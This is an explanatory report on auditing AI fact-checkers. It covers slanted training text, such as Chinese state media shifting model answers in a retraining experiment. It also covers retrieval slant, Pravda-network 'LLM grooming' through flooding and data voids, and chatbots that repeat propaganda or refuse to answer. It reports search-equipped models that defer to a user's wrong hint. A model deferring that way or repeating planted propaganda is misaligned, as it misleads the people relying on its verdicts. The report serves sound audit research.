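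Two of the scores, those of Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral on factual claims, are below 50%. Choosing between two labels by coin toss would score about 50% whatever the mix of true and false claims, so both models must have been wrong in some consistent way, though the accuracy figures don't show which way.

Accuracy varied widely between languages across the five models. GPT-3.5, whose errors were analysed in more detail, got 49.9% of Serbian claims wrong, 46% of Arabic and 41.9% of Polish, against 17.1% of German and 12.5% of Dutch. Its error rate also varied by topic, at 37.1% for claims about the economy and environment and 21.9% for those about health. The rate was highest, at 67.6%, for Serbian claims about the economy and environment that dated from before 2019 and were stated as facts. It was 5.2% for opinions about health in German from 2019 onwards.

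The amount of training text probably doesn't explain all of this, since Polish and Dutch are both widely written online. Each language's claims came from its own fact-checkers, who chose different subjects and used different rating scales, so these figures show where GPT-3.5 failed but not how much of the failure was due to language.

GPT-3.5 scored 66.1% on claims from before its cutoff date and 79.8% on later ones, and GPT-4o scored 72.6% and 80.5%. Llama 3.1 8B also scored about five points higher on the later claims, while the 70B version scored about the same on both. The team had expected higher scores on the older claims, because leakage should have helped with those.

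Developers sometimes update closed models after the official cutoff, and a new claim can concern an old event, so some of the "later" claims may not have been new to the models. Judging by style would also work on new claims, as would a habit of answering "false" if fact-checkers had turned to more obvious falsehoods. An auditor can test for both by pairing each false claim with a true one that differs only in the corrected name or number. A model that relies on style or a default answer will tend to give both claims the same verdict.

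### State media in the training text

To study the language problem, Waight and colleagues started instead with the training text. They focused on state control of the press, mainly in China, and based their argument on six studies because no single one would have been conclusive.

In Study 1, the team looked for Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Their sample of this media had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared the sample with all 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX and counted a match when two texts shared enough five-word sequences that one had probably copied from the other, or both from a third.

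About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched state media text. That is about 41 times the number of CulturaX documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that number leaves out copies of Wikipedia text on other sites. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text the same way it had searched for state media, the ratio was 12 to 1, which is the fairer comparison.

The match rate was about 3% to 24% for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and close to the average for pages about football and the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were other pages that had picked up the wording, so blocking official domains would have removed only a small share of the matches. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but this evidently did not catch passages copied into otherwise different pages.

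Companies don't publish what commercial models train on, so **study 2** tested for memorised text. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave a model the first ten words of each, and counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation was nearly identical to the original. In January 2025, GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, rates at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This shows that the material was probably in the training data. The percentages don't measure how much of it the models can recite, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise.

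In the experiment, Study 3, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model from 2023 that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. Each version then got the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of the model without the extra pretraining and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government, so picking the new version's answer 50% of the time would mean no change.

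After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese prompts almost 80% of the time. All three sets of documents shifted answers in the same direction, and scripted news had the largest effect. The effect spread to other languages and was larger in those that share more characters with simplified Chinese. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. English answers also shifted. The study's supplementary checks include a repeat with Llama 3.1.

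The effect may be less alarming than the small number of articles suggests. Text has more influence when it comes last in training, as the state media articles did here, and the model had been trained on almost no other Chinese text. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among a vast amount of other text. The experiment shows that such text can shift a model, but provides little evidence of how far it has shifted any product.

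In **study 4** the researchers tested those products. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which was which. Nine research assistants chose the answer more favourable to China. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time, but for questions that weren't about China they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to chance. With a language model as the judge, the figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, all in versions from the first half of 2024. In both families the larger model had the larger gap. Some models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but none showed a clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

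**Study 5** repeated the comparison with questions from real people. It used 822 Chinese prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a public log of ChatGPT conversations and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers to the Chinese prompts.

Study 6 extended the test to 37 countries where at least 70% of the national language's speakers live, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Iceland. It used 4,941 prompts to compare answers in each country's language with answers in English. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the country's government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

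Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, so this correlation can't prove causation. The pattern did not appear for questions about the United States or China, which rules out the simple alternative that models give more positive answers about everything in those languages. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

The audited models are now old, but Waight and colleagues report that studies 2, 4 and 6 replicated with the newest models when their paper was published in 2026. Readers can explore the comparisons on the companion website.

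### Favourable answers and wrong verdicts

None of the six studies measured verdicts on claims. A favourable answer can be entirely accurate if it lists a government's real achievements and leaves out its failures. The 84% for GPT-4o therefore doesn't measure what share of Chinese-language claims about China the model would misjudge.

One example from study 3 comes close to a verdict. The original Llama model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on scripted news answered no and described China as a democracy. A checker built on that version would presumably have rated the claim "China is an autocracy" as refuted instead of supported.

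To find out how often this happens, an auditor could assemble a set of claims that flatter a government and a set that damage it, each containing true and false claims, and run the closed-book test in two languages. If state media has shaped the model's verdicts, the miss rate on flattering claims and the false-flag rate on damaging claims should be higher in the language of the controlled press. If both rates are higher in that language for both sets, that would point to poor command of the language instead.

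The closest published results come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about ten false pro-China claims, and the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*). In an earlier NewsGuard audit in seven languages, ten leading models were significantly more likely to produce false claims in Russian and Chinese than in the other languages (NewsGuard, 2025).

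The errors in these audits fall where Waight and colleagues' work would predict. But the 2026 audit used only ten claims, so a single claim that fooled every chatbot in Mandarin but none in English would create a ten-point gap, more than the nine points observed. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap partly to the sources the chatbots rely on, so the live web, where publishers can flood search results, may contribute as much to it as pretraining does. Every claim was false, so the audit could not show whether the chatbots also rejected true claims that embarrass Beijing.

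### Could post-training be the cause?

A developer can also produce a slant directly, by rewarding some answers and penalising others after pretraining. This is the obvious suspicion about Chinese models, because the Chinese government regulates the companies that make them. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, with GPT-4o, and found that DeepSeek gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the prompts.

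NewsGuard's next audit helps separate the two causes. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, tested seven leading Chinese chatbots in August 2026 and found that they failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. They name refusals as the main reason. According to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026), a trade-press report on the audit, the Chinese chatbots declined to respond 24% of the time and the Western ones 0.5%.

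If every refusal was counted as a failure, refusals account for 23.5 of the 29 points between the two groups. They are unlikely to come from pretraining on web text, because refusals usually come from post-training or from a filter that the company places between the model and the user. The developers' controls therefore probably explain about four fifths of the gap.

Even among the questions they answered, the Chinese chatbots failed on about 38% and the Western ones on about 24%. Training text could explain this difference, as could post-training that rewards the official line. Search results could also explain it, since NewsGuard found that the Chinese chatbots relied more on state media. In a separate NewsGuard audit, five Chinese chatbots repeated false claims about as often when asked in English (40%) as in Mandarin (42%), though they gave slightly more non-answers in Mandarin.

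Post-training is a weaker explanation for the slant in Western models. OpenAI and Anthropic have no evident reason to reward answers that favour Beijing, let alone only in Chinese. In study 6 the slant followed press freedom, which counts against the argument that post-training mostly in English makes English answers more critical and leaves other languages as pretraining left them. If that were the cause, small languages should all show a similar slant, including Icelandic and Estonian, whose countries have a free press. Study 3 is more direct evidence, since every version of the model had identical post-training and the answers still differed according to the pretraining text.

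When a checker uses an open model, an auditor can often measure how much lean post-training added or removed, because many developers release both the base model, as it stood after pretraining, and the post-trained version. The auditor computes the lean score for both on the same claims and compares them. Running the model on the auditor's own hardware also bypasses any filter on the company's website, so any refusals that disappear did not come from the model. For a closed chatbot, the auditor can only count the refusals and report them separately.

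The remedy depends on whether the model refused to answer or gave a false answer learned from training text. A refusal leaves the user without an answer but doesn't mislead them, and a system builder can detect it and send the claim to another model. A false answer looks like any other answer, so the builder can't detect it in the same way.

### When fact-checks enter the training data

Training text can also lead a model to the right verdict. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

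A preprint on the same question, *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, tested four frontier models on 63 fabricated stories from eight documented influence operations. It covers 2,268 responses, or nine per model for each story. The models rejected the fabrications in 81% of responses and repeated them in 3%. The other 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the story was true.

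The rejection rate was 93% for stories that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% for the rest. A single published fact-check could be enough to turn a hedged answer into a clear rejection.

The 17-point difference is hard to interpret because fact-checkers don't choose stories at random. They may pick the most widely shared fabrications, which other journalists also debunk, or the easiest to disprove. The overall averages also imply that only around 18 of the 63 stories had a fact-check, so a few unusual ones could shift the result. The models' wording is better evidence that training is responsible, because they echoed the specific vocabulary of a published correction when it had been available before their training ended, though the preprint describes this analysis as exploratory. A firmer test would compare two versions of a model on the same stories with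 search off, one with a training cutoff before the fact-check and one with a cutoff after it.

Turning search off matters here because a model that can search may change its answer when a new fact-check appears, without any further training. From February 2026, Full Fact put questions to several chatbots just before publishing its articles and again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, then later rejected it using Full Fact's own article. Corrections that appear within days and cite the new article almost certainly come from retrieval. Two Gemini models, however, kept calling the image real even after the fact-check was online. Google objected that these models were out of date and said its consumer site consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

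If fact-checks do improve stored knowledge, the benefit is probably uneven. A country or language with few fact-checkers produces fewer corrections for the next model to learn from, so the model will more often hedge on or accept false claims made there. To test for this, an auditor can sort the false claims in a closed-book test by whether anyone had debunked them before the training cutoff, then compare the miss rates of the two sets within each language. If a gap between languages disappears among the debunked claims, that would suggest missing fact-checks are the cause.

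## Testing how search queries select the evidence

In many systems the model also writes the search query, so what it learned in training can affect the verdict before it reads any evidence. If the model is already inclined to rate a claim false, it may search for debunkings and find them. An auditor can test for this by changing the slant of the query and keeping the rest of the system fixed.

### Searching with an imagined document

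Most search programs rank text by how closely it resembles the query. In *FVA-RAG*, Ravishankara (2025) gives the example of someone who asks about the health benefits of eating glass. The closest matches are pages containing "health benefits", "eating" and "glass", and these may well be satire or myths.

HerO's imagined fact-checks are an example of hypothetical document retrieval, in which the model writes the kind of document the search is meant to find and the system fetches real text that resembles it. One common version, HyDE, averages the embeddings of the claim and the imagined passages, as HerO does. The other, Query2doc, joins several copies of the claim to one imagined passage and uses the combined text as the query for a BM25 word search.

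Both methods assume that errors in the imagined passage do little harm, since the system uses it only to search. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) suspected that the methods work because the model reproduces evidence from its training data. The team, which includes developers of HerO, tested seven models on three fact-checking datasets. For each claim, they checked whether the imagined text contained a sentence that followed from the annotators' evidence. With HyDE on AVeriTeC, the text contained such a sentence for 47% to 68% of claims, depending on the model.

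On FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, a search with the claim alone put 26.8% of the annotators' evidence in the top five results. When the search used passages written by GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 40.0% for claims where the passage already contained some of the evidence and 23.4% for the rest. The passages may not have made the search worse for the second group, because the 26.8% covers all claims, and claims on which the model has no information may be harder to search for by any method. The results still suggest caution with new claims. If a model has no evidence to reproduce, it writes the passage without any, and whether that passage treats the claim as true or false will shape the query.

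### Supporting, refuting and balanced queries

Bakke and Heggelund tested what happens when the imagined passages lean one way. They ran HerO on the 500 AVeriTeC claims from their closed-book test, using its default prompt for writing the passages and three others, one to support the claim, one to refute it, and one to present a balanced view. Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight passages per claim under each prompt, and the rest of the system then ran as usual.

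They measured how far the retrieved documents overlapped with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of documents in both sets by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap was lowest between the supporting and refuting searches, at 0.42, and highest between the refuting and balanced ones, at 0.56. If two lists are equally long and their overlap is J, the shared part of each list is 2J / (1 + J). The supporting and refuting searches therefore shared about 59% of their results, and the refuting and balanced searches about 72%. Bakke and Heggelund describe about half the documents as unique to each condition, which is roughly right for the two sets pooled together but too high for each search's own results.

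The order of the results changed too. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank everything in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed, ranged from 0.48 to 0.61. A value of 0.48 means about 74% of document pairs were in the same order in both lists.

The balanced search was closer to the refuting search than to the supporting one, so prompting for balance may not produce a neutral query. This may be because most published fact-checks debunk something, and a model imitating them will tend to sound sceptical.

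The verdicts moved much less than the documents. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompt | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence | AVeriTeC score | Claims with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 142 | 334 | 12 | 12 | 0.518 | 5 |
| Support | 162 | 314 | 12 | 12 | 0.480 | 94 |
| Refute | 142 | 330 | 12 | 16 | 0.490 | 2 |
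| Balanced | 141 | 334 | 16 | 9 | 0.522 | 2 |

The largest change was a shift of 20 claims, or four percentage points, from "refuted" to "supported" under the supporting prompt. However, these are totals, so changes in opposite directions cancel out, and the scores suggest that some did. Under the refuting prompt, the totals differ from the default by only four claims, yet the score fell by 0.028, the equivalent of 14 claims. The average quality of the evidence was the same under both prompts, so some of those 14 were probably changed verdicts that don't show in the totals.

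The last column shows that the model refused to write at least one supporting passage for 94 claims, but refused to write a refuting passage for only two. Bakke and Heggelund argue that this could create a negative bias, because the system searches less effectively for one side of a controversial claim.

The asymmetry may depend more on whether the claims are true than on whether the prompt asks for support or refutation. Most AVeriTeC claims are false, so the supporting prompt usually asked the model to write misinformation, while the refuting prompt usually asked for an accurate correction. An auditor could distinguish the two explanations by counting refusals for true and false claims separately. If the model refuses to refute true claims about as often as it refuses to support false ones, it is avoiding falsehood rather than favouring one side. The count also identified refusals by phrases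 such as "I am unable to", which would include responses in which the model admitted that it could not verify a claim.

The practical effect was also limited. The 214 refusals made up 5.3% of the supporting passages, and about two of the eight passages for each affected claim. With HerO's default prompt, refusals affected only five claims.

### One claim under four prompts

Bakke and Heggelund followed one claim through the whole system because the verdicts on it differed. The claim was that the Republican politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that had to pay $75 million for hospice fraud and "stole from dying people". AVeriTeC's verdict is "refuted". Gaetz's father, Don, helped found the company, Vitas. It was sold in 2004, and the US Justice Department sued it in 2013.

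When the model was asked to support the claim, it named a different company in each of three passages: GelDerm Dermatology, Gelinas Hospice Care and Gelber Group. None of them was Vitas. The refuting passages called the claim unfounded or misleading, and the balanced ones named two more wrong companies.

Even so, all four searches found the same two sentences about the lawsuit. According to one of them, the alleged fraud began when "Gaetz still worked at the company". It gave no first name, and HerO then wrote a question about "Matt Gaetz's company, VITAS". Only the refuting search had a sentence in its top four results clarifying that the company had once belonged to Matt's father, who was not a defendant. That sentence apparently came from a published fact-check.

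With that sentence, the final model's verdict was "refuted", on the grounds that Matt Gaetz was not involved. After the supporting search, the verdict was "conflicting evidence", on the grounds that stealing from dying people is not the same as fraud. The balanced and default searches returned the same top four sentences in the same order, but the default run ended in "not enough evidence" and the balanced run in "refuted". A test that compared only labels would have counted the balanced run as a success, even though its stated reason, that the company was sold before the fraud started, contradicts the allegations in the retrieved text.

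### Why the verdicts stayed stable

Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the final model may rely on a few key pieces of evidence, or that the different documents contained much the same information. The overlap of six in ten fits both explanations.

AVeriTeC's knowledge store probably helped as well. It was built using the annotators' answers, so a slanted query could only reorder a collection that already held good evidence. On the open web, the query also determines which documents are collected.

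HerO also gives its final model all the selected evidence at once, while newer systems often let the model choose what to search for, which results to open and when to stop. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models in this newer kind of system. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. In one experiment, the user either asked only a question or also gave a wrong answer, said they believed it but were not sure, and asked the model to check.

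With the hint, the share of trials in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found evidence against the wrong answer fell by 55.5 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41 and 42 points. Qwen3-Next's search results usually still included the opposing evidence, but the model opened it much less often, and its accuracy fell by 34 points. The hint had no detectable effect on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

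This makes it hard to generalise from HerO's stability, but the experiment also has limits. The search tool matched keywords, so a model that repeated the suggested name in its query would get pages about that name, whether or not it treated the name as correct. The wrong answer also came from the user. When models instead stated their own first guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent, so the large drops may reflect deference to users more than the influence of stored beliefs.

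Putting the document for the wrong answer before the one for the right answer also made nine of the ten models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the evidence in full, they detected an order effect in only one model. This may be another reason the reordered results in HerO did little harm.

### The user's wording

People also slant their searches without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies of this for *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. Participants' search terms leaned towards what they already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24 across six assigned topics). The researchers also randomly assigned people to Google opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", and the two groups ended up with different opinions. When everyone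 in a follow-up on caffeine saw the same results whatever phrase they had been assigned, the difference disappeared, so it had come from the search results rather than the wording alone.

A checker that uses a claim verbatim as a search query takes on the claim's slant, and distinctive phrases are a particular risk. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found that encouraging people to search for information about false news articles made them more likely to believe the articles, by 5.7 percentage points in the first of five experiments. One explanation they discuss is that low-quality publishers repeat unusual phrases, which lead searchers to more pages of the same kind. A neutral query should therefore name the people, event and date, and leave out the claim's catchphrases.

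### Which publishers the model turns to

Even with a neutral query, a model may choose different sources than a person would. *CommunityFact* compared the sites cited by three models with those cited in helpful Community Notes on the same claims. The note writers often cited government sites, news agencies, newspapers, Wikipedia and X itself. Grok-4.3 scored 0.62 on a measure of overlap with a maximum of 1, while GPT-5-nano scored 0.13 and Gemini-2.5-Flash 0.04.

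These scores partly reflect how many links each model cites. Grok averaged 21.9 links per claim and GPT-5-nano averaged 1.0, so Grok had far more chances to match a note. Many of Gemini's links were to Google search pages, so the pages it read can't be identified from them. Overlap with human sources is also a poor guide to accuracy, since Gemini had a higher macro F1 (78.1) than GPT-5-nano (75.6).

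When the researchers gave the models the links from the notes, Grok's macro F1 rose by 2.0 points and GPT-5-nano's by 1.5, while Gemini's didn't change significantly. These gains are small, considering that the labels came from the same notes. An auditor should treat low overlap as a reason to read the model's sources, not as proof of bias.

Models also cite some news outlets more than others. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, gave three small models from 2024 a list of four left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning outlets. They asked each model, without live search, to cite headlines that proved or disproved 12 statements about US politics. When GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku used the list, they mostly cited left-leaning outlets. Gemini 1.5 Flash rarely named any outlet on the list.

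Nearly all the headlines were invented. For GPT-4o mini, a news search found nothing similar to 3,990 of the 4,096 headlines. The preference therefore reflects which outlet names the model associates with the best evidence and doesn't show which outlets had it. The preference could still affect a real search if the model adds an outlet's name to its query, which an auditor can check in the query logs.

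### The three-query test

The test runs each claim through the checker with a supporting, a refuting and a neutral query. *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (2025) describes a precedent, CIBER, a system that looks for both supporting and refuting evidence on scientific claims.

1. **Choose the claims.** Include similar numbers of true and false claims from each group to be compared, preferably from after the model's training cutoff.
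2. **Write the queries.** For the Connery claim, these could be "evidence that Sean Connery refused an Apple commercial", "evidence that Sean Connery did not refuse an Apple commercial" and "Sean Connery Steve Jobs letter". If the system uses imagined passages, change the prompt that produces them. Also record the query the system writes when left alone.
3. **Keep the final question the same.** The model that gives the verdict should always see the claim in the same neutral words. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that nine open models were sensitive to how a question was framed even when the facts stayed fixed. If the slant reaches the final prompt, the auditor can't tell whether the search or the judgement changed the verdict.
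4. **Repeat every query**, at least five times if the budget allows, and mix the order of the runs so that changes on the web affect all three equally.
5. **Save everything**, including the documents, their order, the verdicts and any refusals.

The repeats are necessary because live systems can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent identical prompts asking for lists to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each in July 2026. Two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) repeated the same consumer-product queries on Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini, and the mix of cited sites changed substantially between runs, although the pages themselves were largely stable. A low overlap between supporting and refuting searches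 could therefore be partly due to this variation. The same may be true of Bakke and Heggelund's figures, because they compared different prompts but did not compare repeated runs of the same prompt.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues correct for this when they compare search engines, and the same formula works for queries:

query effect = ½ (J_SS + J_RR) − J_SR

Here J_SS is the average overlap between repeated supporting searches, J_RR is the same for refuting searches, and J_SR is the overlap between the two kinds. If repeated searches overlap by 0.70 and 0.66, and the two kinds overlap by 0.42, the effect is 0.26. If repeated searches overlap by only 0.45 and the two kinds still overlap by 0.42, the effect is 0.03, and the slant of the query has made almost no difference to the results. The auditor can then compare the system's own query with the other two to see which it resembles more.

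The auditor should compare verdicts claim by claim, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If 40 of 500 claims change from "supported" to "refuted" when the query changes and 36 change the other way, 76 verdicts have changed, but the totals move by less than one percentage point. The auditor should subtract from the count of changed verdicts the number that change between identical runs, then calculate the false-flag and miss rates under each query.

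Tests of refuting queries need to include true claims, because without them the queries can look better than they are. Ravishankara's system drafts an answer, searches for evidence against it and revises the answer if it finds a contradiction. With GPT-4o, it got about 80% of TruthfulQA questions right, compared with 71% to 74% for two other methods. But TruthfulQA's questions target popular misconceptions, which suits a system that looks for refutations. Even on these questions, in one comparison, it corrected 124 of the other method's answers but got 60 questions wrong that the other method got right.

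If the documents change but the verdicts don't, the queries may all retrieve equally good evidence, or the final model may be making little use of it. Giving the model documents about an unrelated claim can distinguish these explanations, since a model that uses its evidence should then switch to "not enough evidence". If the verdicts do change, the auditor can pool the documents from all three searches and ask for a new verdict. A model that gets the claim right with the pooled documents was missing evidence, and a broader search should help. If the pooled evidence is good and the model still gets the claim wrong, the problem is how it weighs the evidence.

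## Auditing the sources the web supplies

Even a neutral query from a chatbot can return only pages that someone has published and that the search engine ranks highly. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), an audit of chatbots' answers about current news, over 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or missing the relevant one.

Most research on unreliable sources concerns state propaganda, though domestic partisan sites could have a similar effect. Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat propaganda. One explanation is flooding, in which propagandists publish the same claims many times so that crawlers and search engines pick them up. The other is data voids, topics with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the search results.

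### The Pravda network

The best-known example of flooding is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers and publish it in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) gives the fullest account. Viginum, a French government agency that tracks foreign disinformation, first identified the network in February 2024. It found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the sites.

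The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, but hardly anyone reads them. One of its English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for RT, a Russian state outlet. Publishing this much for so few people makes more sense if the intended audience is software. Viginum found that the network uses search optimisation to raise its pages in search rankings.

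John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow whose stories the network has spread, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard doesn't identify him as an operator of the network, so his remark is better evidence of propagandists' hopes than of the network's purpose.

The American Sunlight Project calls the tactic "LLM grooming", a term that covers two ways the articles could reach a chatbot's answers. They could become part of a model's training data, as scripted Chinese news has, or the chatbot could find them when it searches the web.

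NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no real response in 18%. In 56 answers, they linked to the network's articles containing false claims. Six of the ten accepted the premise when asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, which had never been available in Ukraine.

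The links understate the network's reach if chatbots also get its material through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles, most prominently in Russian, Ukrainian, Bashkir and Tatar. A chatbot that relied on one of those articles would cite Wikipedia rather than the Pravda site.

There is also experimental evidence that retrieving such pages makes a system's answers worse. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles and had AI systems search them for evidence. The systems' answers became less factual and varied more between languages, especially when the articles came from outlets aimed at foreign audiences. The systems searched a collection of state media, so the experiment can't show how often a live web search would return the same material.

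### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids in 2019 as a weakness of search engines. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argued that the same weakness explains most chatbot citations of Pravda sites.

Researchers wrote 13 yes-or-no questions and put them to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three covered well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five covered details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The team asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

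Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to Pravda sites. Of those 34, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions, which the team regarded as highly specific, and 20 were responses to questions based on Pravda stories. No answers about the three well-known claims contained such links. The team argued that if flooding had worked, links would have appeared across all types of question.

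Most of the answers with Pravda links did not endorse the claim either, though four used the links to support it. Ten described conflicting reports, ten called the claim unverified, and nine connected it with outlets or campaigns known for disinformation. Only one warned that the Pravda site itself was such an outlet.

NewsGuard's own work supports part of this explanation. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, reports that chatbots do well on events that the international press has covered heavily. When NewsGuard asked the leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, all but DeepSeek correctly described it as a Russian atrocity.

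The pattern across questions is weaker evidence than one would expect from 416 answers, because all 34 links came from five questions. Five questions picked at random from the 13 would include none of the three well-known claims about 20% of the time. Copilot produced 28 of the links and Grok-2 the other six, so the result may also reflect one chatbot's search engine more than chatbots in general.

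### Why one audit found 33% and the other 5%

The two audits took place within a few weeks of each other and used some of the same claims, but they measured different things.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign | Neutral only |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
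| Failures | 33% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The wording probably explains much of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, and the company didn't publish separate results for each style. The chatbots received 150 malign prompts and gave about 151 false answers, so in the extreme case, complying with every malign prompt would account for nearly all of them. But four chatbots also repeated a false claim as fact when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

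Differences in coding widened the gap further. If a chatbot repeated a false claim and then urged caution, NewsGuard counted the answer as misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Their other 95% therefore includes hedged answers as well as debunks. They criticise NewsGuard for counting claims as repeated when the chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, answers that classify a claim as misinformation count as a "debunk", but nobody outside the company can check how its analysts applied those rules without the full set of answers.

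The choice of chatbots may have mattered too. NewsGuard also tested six that Alyukov and colleagues did not, including Perplexity, Meta AI and Mistral's Le Chat, and didn't publish individual scores.

Timing is another possible cause. NewsGuard's report, which debunked several of the claims, had been online for almost seven weeks by the time of the second audit. A chatbot that searched for the Truth Social story in April could find a correction that did not exist when NewsGuard ran its test. AI companies also had time to respond, and Sadeghi reports that by May some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites.

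The two audits are much closer on links to Pravda sites, which take little judgement to code. NewsGuard's figure is 12%, compared with 8% in the other audit. Two of NewsGuard's ten chatbots never cited sources, and leaving them out raises its figure to about 16%.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells ratings of news sources, and when it published the audit, it launched a service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations. That is a reason to want the prompts and answers made public, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. Alyukov and colleagues published all 13 of their questions and put their materials in an open archive.

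### Flooding and voids together

Volume matters most where reliable pages are scarce. Suppose, as a simplification, that a search engine picks pages on a topic at random. The expected share of false pages among the results is then:

share = F / (F + R)

where F is the number of false pages and R the number of reliable ones. On a topic with 1,000 reliable pages, increasing the false pages from 1 to 100 raises their share from 0.1% to 9%. On a topic with five reliable pages, the same increase raises it from 17% to 95%. Real search engines rank pages by quality and remove some duplicates, which weakens the effect of copying. Even so, flooding would do most of its damage on niche questions, which is where Alyukov and colleagues found the Pravda links. Their result is therefore evidence against flooding through training data, if that would affect answers on all sorts of topics, but it doesn't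 rule out flooding through search.

Propagandists can also create the void by inventing something nobody has written about. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. There was no such pilot, so no reliable page about him existed. Anyone who searched for his name and the strike would find the invented story first, and Sadeghi reports that several chatbots repeated it as fact.

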